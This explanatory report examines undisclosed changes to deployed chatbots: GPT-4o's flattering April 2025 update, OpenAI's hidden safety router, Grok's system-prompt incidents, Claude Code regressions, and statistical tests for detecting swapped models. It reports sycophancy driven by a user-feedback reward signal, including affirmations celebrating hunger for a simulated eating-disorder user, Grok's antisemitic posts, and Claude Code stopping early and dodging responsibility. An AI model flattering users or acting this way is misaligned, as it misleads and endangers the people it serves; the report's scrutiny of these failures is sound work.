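OpenAI gave notice of the update on 25 April, though later accounts disagree on this, partly because the company wrote in a post on 2 May that it "didn't proactively announce it". Neowin (2025) reproduces a post of 25 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". LatestLY's *OpenAI Releases Improved GPT-4o With Memory Saving, Enhanced STEM Problem-Solving* quoted the 25 April entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* a day later, so that entry is also genuine. The entry for 29 April is a less reliable record of that day because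 it links to the 2 May post, which means OpenAI must have edited it afterwards.

The release note of 25 April lists better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users, however, complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when asked by someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

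ChatGPT answers saved that week could have come from the old model, the updated model, or the updated model with a new system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could get different versions at the same moment. OpenAI published no identifier for the update or for the version it restored. According to Neowin, the update was not available through the API at first, so automated API tests would have missed it.

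### What OpenAI's later accounts added

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called this explanation "relatively thin". The 2 May account is much better and explains how the training went wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

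An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weights (primary / feedback) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Changing from the first set of weights to the second makes training favour flattery instead of honesty, although neither answer's scores have changed. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

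OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch review included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

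OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so it could not have put a figure for it in the release note. The note also omitted doubts that OpenAI knew some testers had, but release notes rarely include such doubts. The simplest explanation is that the company didn't understand what it had released, and nothing public suggests that it hid the sycophancy on purpose.

### Why a truthful note can be useless

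Altman's claim of "improved personality" may have been true by OpenAI's own measure, since the users in the A/B test liked the new version. But he called the change an improvement without describing it.

If a model agrees with 30% of users' false statements, one update might cut that rate to 10% and another might raise it to 60%. Users might like the first for its candour and the second because they enjoy being agreed with, so a company could honestly announce either as an improved personality. A researcher who read the announcement would be no better able to guess whether the rate had risen or fallen, and wouldn't even know to test it.

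OpenAI has been fairly open about the difficulty. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, it introduced a GPT-4o update with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that measuring and communicating changes in behaviour was still a research problem. That is a reasonable excuse for not having a complete description, but a weak one for offering no evidence, because a company can publish a model's answers to the same fifty prompts before and after an update without understanding why they differ.

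Some of OpenAI's later release notes are more useful. On 15 August 2025 the company announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, and gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of what users would see. Researchers can count those phrases. OpenAI also said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but it gave no score. It had published a sycophancy score in the GPT-5 system card a week earlier, so a new one would have let readers compare the two.

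### Messages sent to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It gave no start date.

Users discovered the switching for themselves around 27 September. ChatGPT's replies come with technical data that the website doesn't normally display, including the name of the model that wrote them. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and found that some replies came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used the user's name for the chatbot, went to the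 safety model.

The data are good evidence of a switch, because OpenAI's software supplied the model's name, but much weaker evidence of what triggered it. Lex was clearly angry with OpenAI and worked from one person's conversations, and the two prompts differ in both the praise and the name. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that other users confirmed similar results and that a second hidden model seemed to handle requests that might be illegal.

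OpenAI confirmed the main point within a day or so. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI's post of 2 September had given "acute distress" only as an example, so the broader wording didn't strictly contradict it, although critics thought it did. Still, few readers of that post would have expected a thank-you to trigger the router.

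The routing was a silent update by the definition used here, because OpenAI had announced a plan without tying the change to a date or to the model users got. OpenAI first mentioned the routing in its release notes on 3 October, in an entry announcing a change to it. Sensitive messages sent to GPT-5's automatic mode or to a non-reasoning model would now go to an updated GPT-5 Instant. The entry doesn't give the date routing began. A study that tested GPT-4o with emotional prompts in late September may therefore have measured a different model for some of its questions.

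For anyone testing the ChatGPT website, a label on a reply is more useful than a dated release note, because the label can show which model answered a particular message and the note can't. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's description of one such label, "Used GPT-5", which sometimes appears under rerouted replies.

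### Grok's three prompt incidents

All three of xAI's explanations involved the system prompt, at least in part.

In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

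On 14 May, the Grok account that answers people on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorized change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not name the person who made the change. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review "every prompt change".

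The July incident was the first real test of that promise. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and a reader of the repository would naturally have blamed the new line.

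xAI gave a different explanation. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which was independent of the language model and had been active for 16 hours, according to Wccftech. This had brought back an old instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this sentence does not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. The repository was supposed to show the public what Grok had been told, and it was missing the text that xAI itself held responsible.

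The company's account may be correct, but it is hard to check because the public line changed only days before the posts and both lines push the model in the same direction. Testing the same model with each line alone would help separate their effects, but outsiders would also need the upstream code.

### What a version history of prompts records

A complete repository is far more exact than a release note because each change, called a commit, stores the time and every word added or removed. In mid-July xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said. Willison (2025) shows that xAI fixed this by adding a sentence telling Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate commit told Grok not to trust web sources about its own identity, and xAI later added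 the words "even when asked". A tester could use those sentences to design an experiment, such as counting searches for Musk's views before and after the change.

The history records only prompt text. The repository can stay the same when xAI retrains the model, tightens a filter, or changes the code that decides which posts from X the model reads before it answers. The sycophancy update to GPT-4o came from retraining, so a public prompt repository would have recorded only OpenAI's attempted repair on the Sunday night.

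A commit also doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use. xAI copied its prompts into the repository by hand, so the time of a commit isn't necessarily the time of the change, and events in July showed that the copy could be incomplete. Users can ask a chatbot to print its prompt and compare it with the published one, but this check is unreliable. When Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, appeared to refuse, Willison first suspected deliberate secrecy, then a display fault. He also noted that a prompt it did print might have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

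Even so, xAI was more open than most. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of the eight developers it compared in November 2025, xAI and Anthropic, published system prompts for their leading chatbots. Anthropic's published versions left out descriptions of the model's tools. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to include the system prompt in their model reports, but those reports go to the AI Office rather than to the public.

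### The promises and the 2026 record

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. It kept the promise ten days later with a note about a small change to the system prompt for image generation. On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI had deployed that version less than a week earlier, but the release notes have no entry for the deployment, so users learned of the update only because OpenAI withdrew it.

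The notes for 2026 are better, with some large exceptions. An entry for 22 January identifies the system prompt as the part that changed. One for 16 March contains a promise of fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which is easy to test. But none of the four entries between January and May about changes to an existing model's style gives a measurement or describes a known weakness in the new answers.

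The most serious lapse concerned how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings on 10 January and accidentally shortened Extended as well. It cut Standard again on 3 February. People who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for 25 days, until OpenAI repaired Extended on 4 February and disclosed all of these changes in the release notes. OpenAI was frank about the dates and the mistake, but didn't say how large any of the cuts were.

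Researchers also have to combine several of OpenAI's records. The developer changelog lists an update to "chat-latest" on 28 May 2026, and the model release notes for that day describe GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. Those notes have no matching entries for the "chat-latest" updates of 24 June and 6 August, although OpenAI published a system card in August for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. Developers can avoid many of these changes by using dated snapshots, which outside monitoring has found to be stable, but ChatGPT users can't choose a snapshot.

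In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, showed that the last commit to xAI's public prompt repository was six months old. It is more likely that xAI stopped publishing changes there than that it left its prompts alone for half a year, since it edited them several times in July 2025 alone.

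## Claude in 2025 and 2026: quality drops, user evidence and company postmortems

Claude's two best-documented drops in quality led users to complain of worse answers in August 2025 and March 2026. Users noticed each problem weeks before anyone could explain it. Anthropic eventually confirmed both problems and blamed the software around the model. Choosing a dated snapshot would not have protected customers from either drop.

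### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September 2025 describes three separate faults in the servers that run Claude. In the first, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long prompts, of up to a million tokens. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of the company's text, puts the share at 0.8% on 5 August. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spreads traffic between servers, which made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

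The affected answers were spread unevenly across users. Routing was "sticky", as Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem*, so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users could therefore get a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. If each request had gone to a random server, everyone in that hour would have received about one affected answer in six.

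The second fault put odd characters or broken code into answers. The third affected how the software chooses the next token. To save time, it draws from a shortlist of the highest-scoring tokens, and a bug on Google's TPU chips could leave the best token off the list.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad step did not necessarily lower a test score. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which made it hard to examine the failures people described. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits "detailed community reports" with helping to isolate the bugs. Anthropic first published dates for the faults there on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began.

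Many users had suspected that Anthropic served a weaker model at busy times to save money. The company denied ever doing this, and the faults it described are enough to explain the complaints. Outsiders could not check the denial, because a request for Sonnet 4 carried the same model name whichever server answered it.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The 2026 complaints centred on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In its postmortem of 23 April, Anthropic traced them to three changes in the tool's settings, code and system prompt.

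The first change was to the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users said they preferred the better answers, and Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April.

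The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. The server keeps a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, to avoid reprocessing it, but deletes the copy after a period without activity. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to remove old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it did so on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

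If a programmer came back from lunch and Claude then made ten decisions, by the tenth its context would still contain all its edits but almost none of the reasons for them. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Each time the bug removed reasoning, the conversation also stopped matching the cached copy, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

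The third change came on 16 April, along with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. It did not name the test or say how many tasks it included, so outsiders can't judge how precise the 3% is.

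### Why they looked like one decline

Two customers with the same model could have quite different experiences. The table draws on the postmortem and the Claude Code changelog to compare two subscribers who both used Opus 4.6 with default settings and installed each update promptly. "Lost reasoning" applied only to sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

| 2026 | Subscriber on the Max plan | Subscriber on the Team plan |
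|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | Lower effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, lost reasoning | Lower effort, lost reasoning |
| 7–9 April | Lower effort, lost reasoning | Lost reasoning |
| 10–15 April | Lower effort | None |
| 16–19 April | Lower effort, length limit | Length limit |
| 20–21 April | Lower effort | None |

The Team subscriber would have seen an improvement on 10 April and a new decline six days later. Users who had manually set the effort to high would have avoided the first problem, and those who never left a session idle would have avoided the second. On a forum they all used, complaints appeared almost every day for seven weeks, and the symptoms didn't match. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

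Anthropic's staff were poorly placed to notice because, as InfoQ (2026) points out, they were using different builds of the program from the public. An internal experiment made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews, and finding the cause took more than a week.

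Outside benchmarks would probably have missed at least the third change, the length limit, which was in place for four days. MarginLab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on programming tasks every day. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a day's 50 tasks can reveal only changes of about 13.8 points or more, and 350 tasks can reveal changes of 4.8 points or more. Detecting a 3-point drop would take roughly 800 to 1,100 tasks, or two to three weeks of daily runs.

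### What one team's logs recorded

The most detailed evidence from users came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs AMD's AI group. She filed a report on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her set-up ran more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once on projects that included an AI compiler, which prepares AI models to run on particular chips (ai-suka, 2026). The report covers 6,852 session logs saved by Claude Code, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

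Claw Times gives the main results:

- Before each edit, Claude had read code 6.6 times on average. This fell to 2.
- The team used a script to catch Claude when it stopped too early, asked for needless permission or avoided responsibility for a problem. The script recorded no cases before 8 March and an average of ten a day from then until the end of the month.
- Claude rewrote whole files more often instead of changing only the lines it needed to.

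The report also estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. This estimate is less direct than the other measures because the later logs no longer contained readable reasoning. Each reasoning block still carried an encrypted signature, and the report used its length to roughly estimate the length of the hidden text.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code (bcherny on Hacker News), objected to this part of the analysis. Anthropic had started hiding reasoning from the screen, which also kept it out of the locally stored logs, but he said this changed neither the reasoning nor how much of it the model was allowed to do. An analyst could therefore mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The risk was greater than usual here because the analyst was Claude Opus 4.6. A reader in the Hacker News thread *Issue* quotes the passage where the report names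 the model as its author.

Cherny's objection is reasonable, but it applies only to the estimate of reasoning. Hiding text from the screen would not make Claude read fewer files before an edit, and the log records each read whether or not the reasoning is visible. The count of zero before 8 March is weaker evidence because it means little unless the script, or an equivalent search of the older logs, also covered that period.

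The logs are therefore strong evidence that Claude Code behaved differently for this team in March. They come from one team with unusually demanding work, so they can't show how many other users had the same problem. Editing a file after hardly reading it is usually a bad sign, but the logs don't directly measure the quality of the finished code.

### Why the logs could not establish the cause

Differences between logs from before and after a date can reflect anything else that changed around that time. The changelog lists 22 releases of Claude Code from 4 March to 1 April. The team's projects, instructions and number of simultaneous sessions may also have changed.

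The report's explanation depended heavily on timing. *Claude Code Quality Regression* (Septryana, 2026) repeats the claim that quality fell just as Anthropic began to hide Claude's reasoning, and that the company had cut the reasoning at the same time. If Anthropic hid the reasoning in the same week as it lowered the default effort, the logs would look much the same whether or not hiding it had any effect.

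Anthropic's later account confirms that users had noticed a real problem, but it only partly fits the logs. The length limit appeared two weeks after Laurenzo filed her report, and the reasoning bug appeared only a week before it. The lower default effort is the best candidate to explain the jump on 8 March, because it was the only one of the three changes made before the jump, four days earlier.

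But it can't explain a fall in reasoning by late February. Cherny pointed instead to the 9 February launch of Opus 4.6, which introduced "adaptive" reasoning, where the model adjusts how long it thinks rather than working to a fixed budget. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, since a model might save time on easy steps without losing quality. But a Hacker News user took another comment by Cherny to mean that the adaptive mode sometimes allowed too little reasoning, and asked if that was a separate bug. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive reasoning among the causes, so it may be incomplete even if it is accurate about the three changes it covers.

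Users could have tested some of these explanations, because Claude Code let them restore high effort or turn off adaptive reasoning. A fair experiment would be to run the same version on the same tasks many times, at medium and at high effort. If reads per edit returned to about six at high effort, the default effort setting would be the likely cause, but if they stayed at two, the cause would have to be something else.

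### Were the changes quiet?

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected any suggestion that it had not been open with users and said its postmortem had fully documented the technical causes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading the tool for seven weeks. Anthropic defends the effort change by saying it showed users a dialog explaining it. Cherny added that the program displayed the effort level the first few times people opened it.

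The changelog supports Anthropic's account of the first change. In the entry for version 2.1.68, dated 4 March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 "now defaults to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers" and explained how to change the setting. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* copied the entry within hours of the release, so Anthropic did not add this later. Anthropic gave those subscribers a date and a version number for the change, so it was not a silent update as defined here.

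Still, many users could have missed the change. One programmer told Cherny that he had not known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work. On 10 March Anthropic replaced a permanent effort icon with a brief notification. In the entry, Anthropic also called medium effort a "sweet spot" without mentioning that its own tests had found slightly lower intelligence, much as OpenAI had announced its flattering GPT-4o update as an improvement. The entry named only Max and Team subscribers on Opus 4.6, but later entries show that medium had also been the default for Pro and Enterprise customers, for Claude Code users with an API key, and on Sonnet 4.6.

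The record of the other two changes is much worse:

| Event | Changelog entry at the time |
|---|---|
| 4 March: default effort lowered | Yes, for Opus 4.6 on the Max and Team plans |
| 26 March: old reasoning removed after an idle hour | None |
| 7 April: high effort restored | Yes, but not for Pro or Max subscribers |
| 10 April: reasoning bug fixed | None |
| 16 April: length limit added | None |

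The entries for 26 March and 10 April could mislead a careful reader. One on 26 March announced a prompt that suggested clearing the conversation when a user returned after at least 75 minutes, which sounds similar but is a different feature. One of the many fixes listed for 10 April was for conversations that lost their context when users resumed them, but this was a separate bug in how the program loaded old sessions.

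Anthropic could not have announced the bug before it knew about it, but it did know that it was removing old reasoning from idle sessions, and by 10 April it knew enough to fix the bug. Users learned of the fix 13 days later. Anthropic did not disclose the removal of old reasoning or the length limit until the postmortem. No public evidence shows that it left these changes out of the changelog to avoid embarrassment, and it may not have thought they belonged there.

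The changelog also contradicts the postmortem on one date. Anthropic told users that it had reversed the effort change on 7 April and that all three issues were resolved by 20 April. But the 7 April entry covers only API-key, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise customers. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* and Anthropic's own digest, *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), both show that Pro and Max subscribers on the 4.6 models did not get the reversal until version 2.1.117 on 22 April. Their default had been lower for 49 days, not the 34 that the postmortem implies. The postmortem, published the day after that release, correctly described high effort as the default for everyone on those models but did not mention the 22 April change.

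### What outsiders could and could not check

All three changes were in Claude Code itself, so they left traces on users' own computers. The reasoning bug added an instruction to each request, and the length limit was part of the prompt that the program sent, so a programmer who recorded that traffic could have found both. Version 2.1.111, which Anthropic released on the same day as the length limit, added a setting that logs requests in full. But the complaints gave people little idea of where to look for this evidence.

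Only Anthropic knew why it had made each change, what its tests had found beforehand and how many people each problem affected. It published the reasons and some of the test results, but not the number of people affected.

Anthropic said it could "immediately confirm" that its API and the systems that run its models were unaffected. This is the hardest claim to check. Willison accepted that the models were not to blame, and the three faults do account for most of the symptoms. But to verify Anthropic's claim, an outsider would have needed repeated answers from the same snapshot through the API, collected before and after 4 March. Even if those answers were stable, a problem could still have affected any servers that handled only Claude Code's requests. The 2025 routing fault is a good reason not to assume that two requests for the same model are handled the same way.

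Claude's reasoning is even harder to examine. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna found a 600-character signature in his own session logs but no reasoning text. Anthropic holds the key to the signature, and the API returns a summary of the reasoning unless the customer has an enterprise agreement. Anthropic has an understandable motive, since competitors could train their own models on the full text. But users who suspect Claude is thinking less must rely on indirect signs, such as the length of a signature or the number of files Claude reads.

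After the postmortem, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, to release risky changes gradually and to have more employees use the public version. These measures should catch more faults before they reach customers. Anthropic did not promise to list prompt changes in the changelog.

Some later records are clearer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers that the model's default effort is medium. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic noted in the Claude Code changelog that the program could now drop Claude's earlier reasoning when users resumed certain old conversations. It had left a change of this kind out of the changelog in March.

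## Comparing a model's answers with earlier answers or a reference copy

Since 2023, researchers have published before-and-after comparisons like the one needed to check Anthropic's claim about its API. Several of the newer tests cost less than a dollar and can usually detect a swapped model from a few hundred answers. They are much worse at detecting light compression of the same model, and they can't show whether a difference comes from the model, its settings or the software around it.

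### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known comparison is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley. OpenAI offered March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the team could ask both snapshots of each model the same questions. The first version of the study tested the models on identifying prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles.

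The prime number test attracted the most attention. The team asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. In a typical March answer, GPT-4 listed the possible factors correctly but gave a result without dividing by any of them.

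Suppose that each version simply had a habit, and ignored the number in the question:

| Numbers in the test | Says "prime" 97.6% of the time | Says "prime" 2.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| 500 composites | 2.4% correct | 97.6% correct |
| All 1,000 | 50% correct | 50% correct |

Neither version in this table can identify a prime, yet a test with only primes would show a collapse in accuracy. The code results had a similar flaw. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, and the study checked only whether the whole answer would run, not whether the code was correct.

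Chen and colleagues later revised the study to cover seven tasks and include composite numbers. In the revised version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The Harvard Data Science Review had published the study by March 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*).

A score of 84% is too high for a model that calls nearly everything prime, but the choice of composites may explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. About two thirds of composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. On an equal mix of primes and randomly chosen composites, a model that called only those numbers composite would score about 84%. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, but even the revised score is weak evidence that it can test for primes.

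### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with the right prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They argue that capabilities come mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while developers regularly change behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. The distinction is less clear now that developers also use later training to add skills, but it still matters when interpreting test results, because a lower score could come from a change in either capability or behaviour.

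Varying the prompt is one way to tell a lost capability from a change in behavior. Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's drop in accuracy on prime numbers to the model becoming less likely to reason step by step when told to. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version often just answered yes or no. If a different wording restored the old accuracy, the capability would still be there. Rewording probably wouldn't have helped on this task, because the model didn't really check whether numbers were prime even when it answered step by step.

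The study was therefore good evidence that an update can change a model's behaviour drastically, but poor evidence for the popular theory that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money. Zaharia confirmed that the team wasn't suggesting OpenAI had done so. If a company's software depends on a certain form of answer, a change in form can do as much damage as a lost ability. For example, a program that runs GPT-4's code directly will fail if the model starts adding text around the code, however good the code is.

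OpenAI had also labelled the two versions and kept both available, so the study didn't detect a silent update. If the company had replaced a model without saying so, the team would have needed answers saved from the old version before the change to make a comparison.

### Model equality testing

A test with right and wrong answers can miss a change that leaves the score the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that one endpoint returns answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for another endpoint. The hypothesis to test is

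*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*)

for every prompt in the test. *P* can be a copy of the model that the tester runs, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Since no answer has to be correct, the prompts can ask for essays or conversation as well as arithmetic.

The test measures the gap between the two sets of answers with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

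Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the first endpoint, *q* and *q*′ are two from the second, *k* measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. If the endpoints behave alike, answers from different endpoints are as similar as answers from the same endpoint, so the result is about zero.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to name a colour, four times in May and four times in June:

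- May: red, red, red, blue
- June: red, blue, blue, blue

Let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't, as in *AgentProv* (2026), a test of which tools AI agents choose. Three of the six pairs of May answers match, and so do three of the six pairs of June answers, so the first two averages are both 0.5. Six of the 16 pairs with one answer from each month match, so the third average is 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

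A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 0.25 could easily arise by chance. The tester pools the eight answers, splits them at random into two groups of four, and recalculates the MMD. If the month made no difference, the real grouping should look like any other. There are 70 ways to split these answers, and 34 of them give an MMD of at least 0.25. This share, 49%, is the p-value, and it means the eight answers are no evidence of a change. With 40 answers a month in the same proportions, only about 15 splits in a million would give an MMD that large.

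Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. "Blue sky" and "blue sea" match at six of eight characters. The test needed fewer samples with this count, which is related to the Hamming distance, than with the other measures they tried. However, an appendix to the 2024 version of *Model Equality Testing* explains that the count only compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how tokens combine. If one model answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often and another answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often, the MMD between them is zero, although they never give the same answer.

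### What the test found at hosting companies

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. It was also good at detecting fine-tuning. After they briefly trained Llama 3 8B on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time using prompts about Wikipedia articles. An outside tester who doesn't know what a developer changed may therefore still notice the change with unrelated prompts.

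In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The 11 failures were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale had none. The team set the threshold so that an unchanged endpoint would fail about 1% of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain 11 failures. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

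An endpoint can fail the test even when the company is serving the right model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as Llama 3 8B differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its answers also appeared less varied than the original's, which a changed sampling setting could cause even with the right weights in place. A modified model can also pass. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, and its endpoints passed every test. The quantization may have had little effect, or the test may have been too weak to detect it.

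The test also gives a false result if the reference copy receives a different prompt. Software adds standard text around a user's message before passing it to a model, and for Llama 3.1 the default version of that text included the current date. The team compared prompt lengths, found that the hosting companies were not using this version, and changed its reference copy to match. Otherwise, the date could have caused some of the differences.

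### Ranking answers against a local copy

A provider that wants to cheat has ways to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a full-precision Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test flagged the mixture no more often than its false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognize prompts from a well-known benchmark and send only those to the real model. Looking for identical answers doesn't work, because outputs from hosting companies never exactly matched the team's local ones over 100 prompts, even when the software always chose the top-ranked token.

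Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, designed a test that is harder to recognize. It sends each prompt to the provider only once and takes the prompts from real conversations. The tester also needs a local copy of the model that the provider claims to serve. For each prompt, the test works as follows:

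1. The tester collects one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy.
2. The local copy scores all 101 answers. At each step it ranks every possible next token by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made of tokens ranked 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0.46. Less typical answers score higher.
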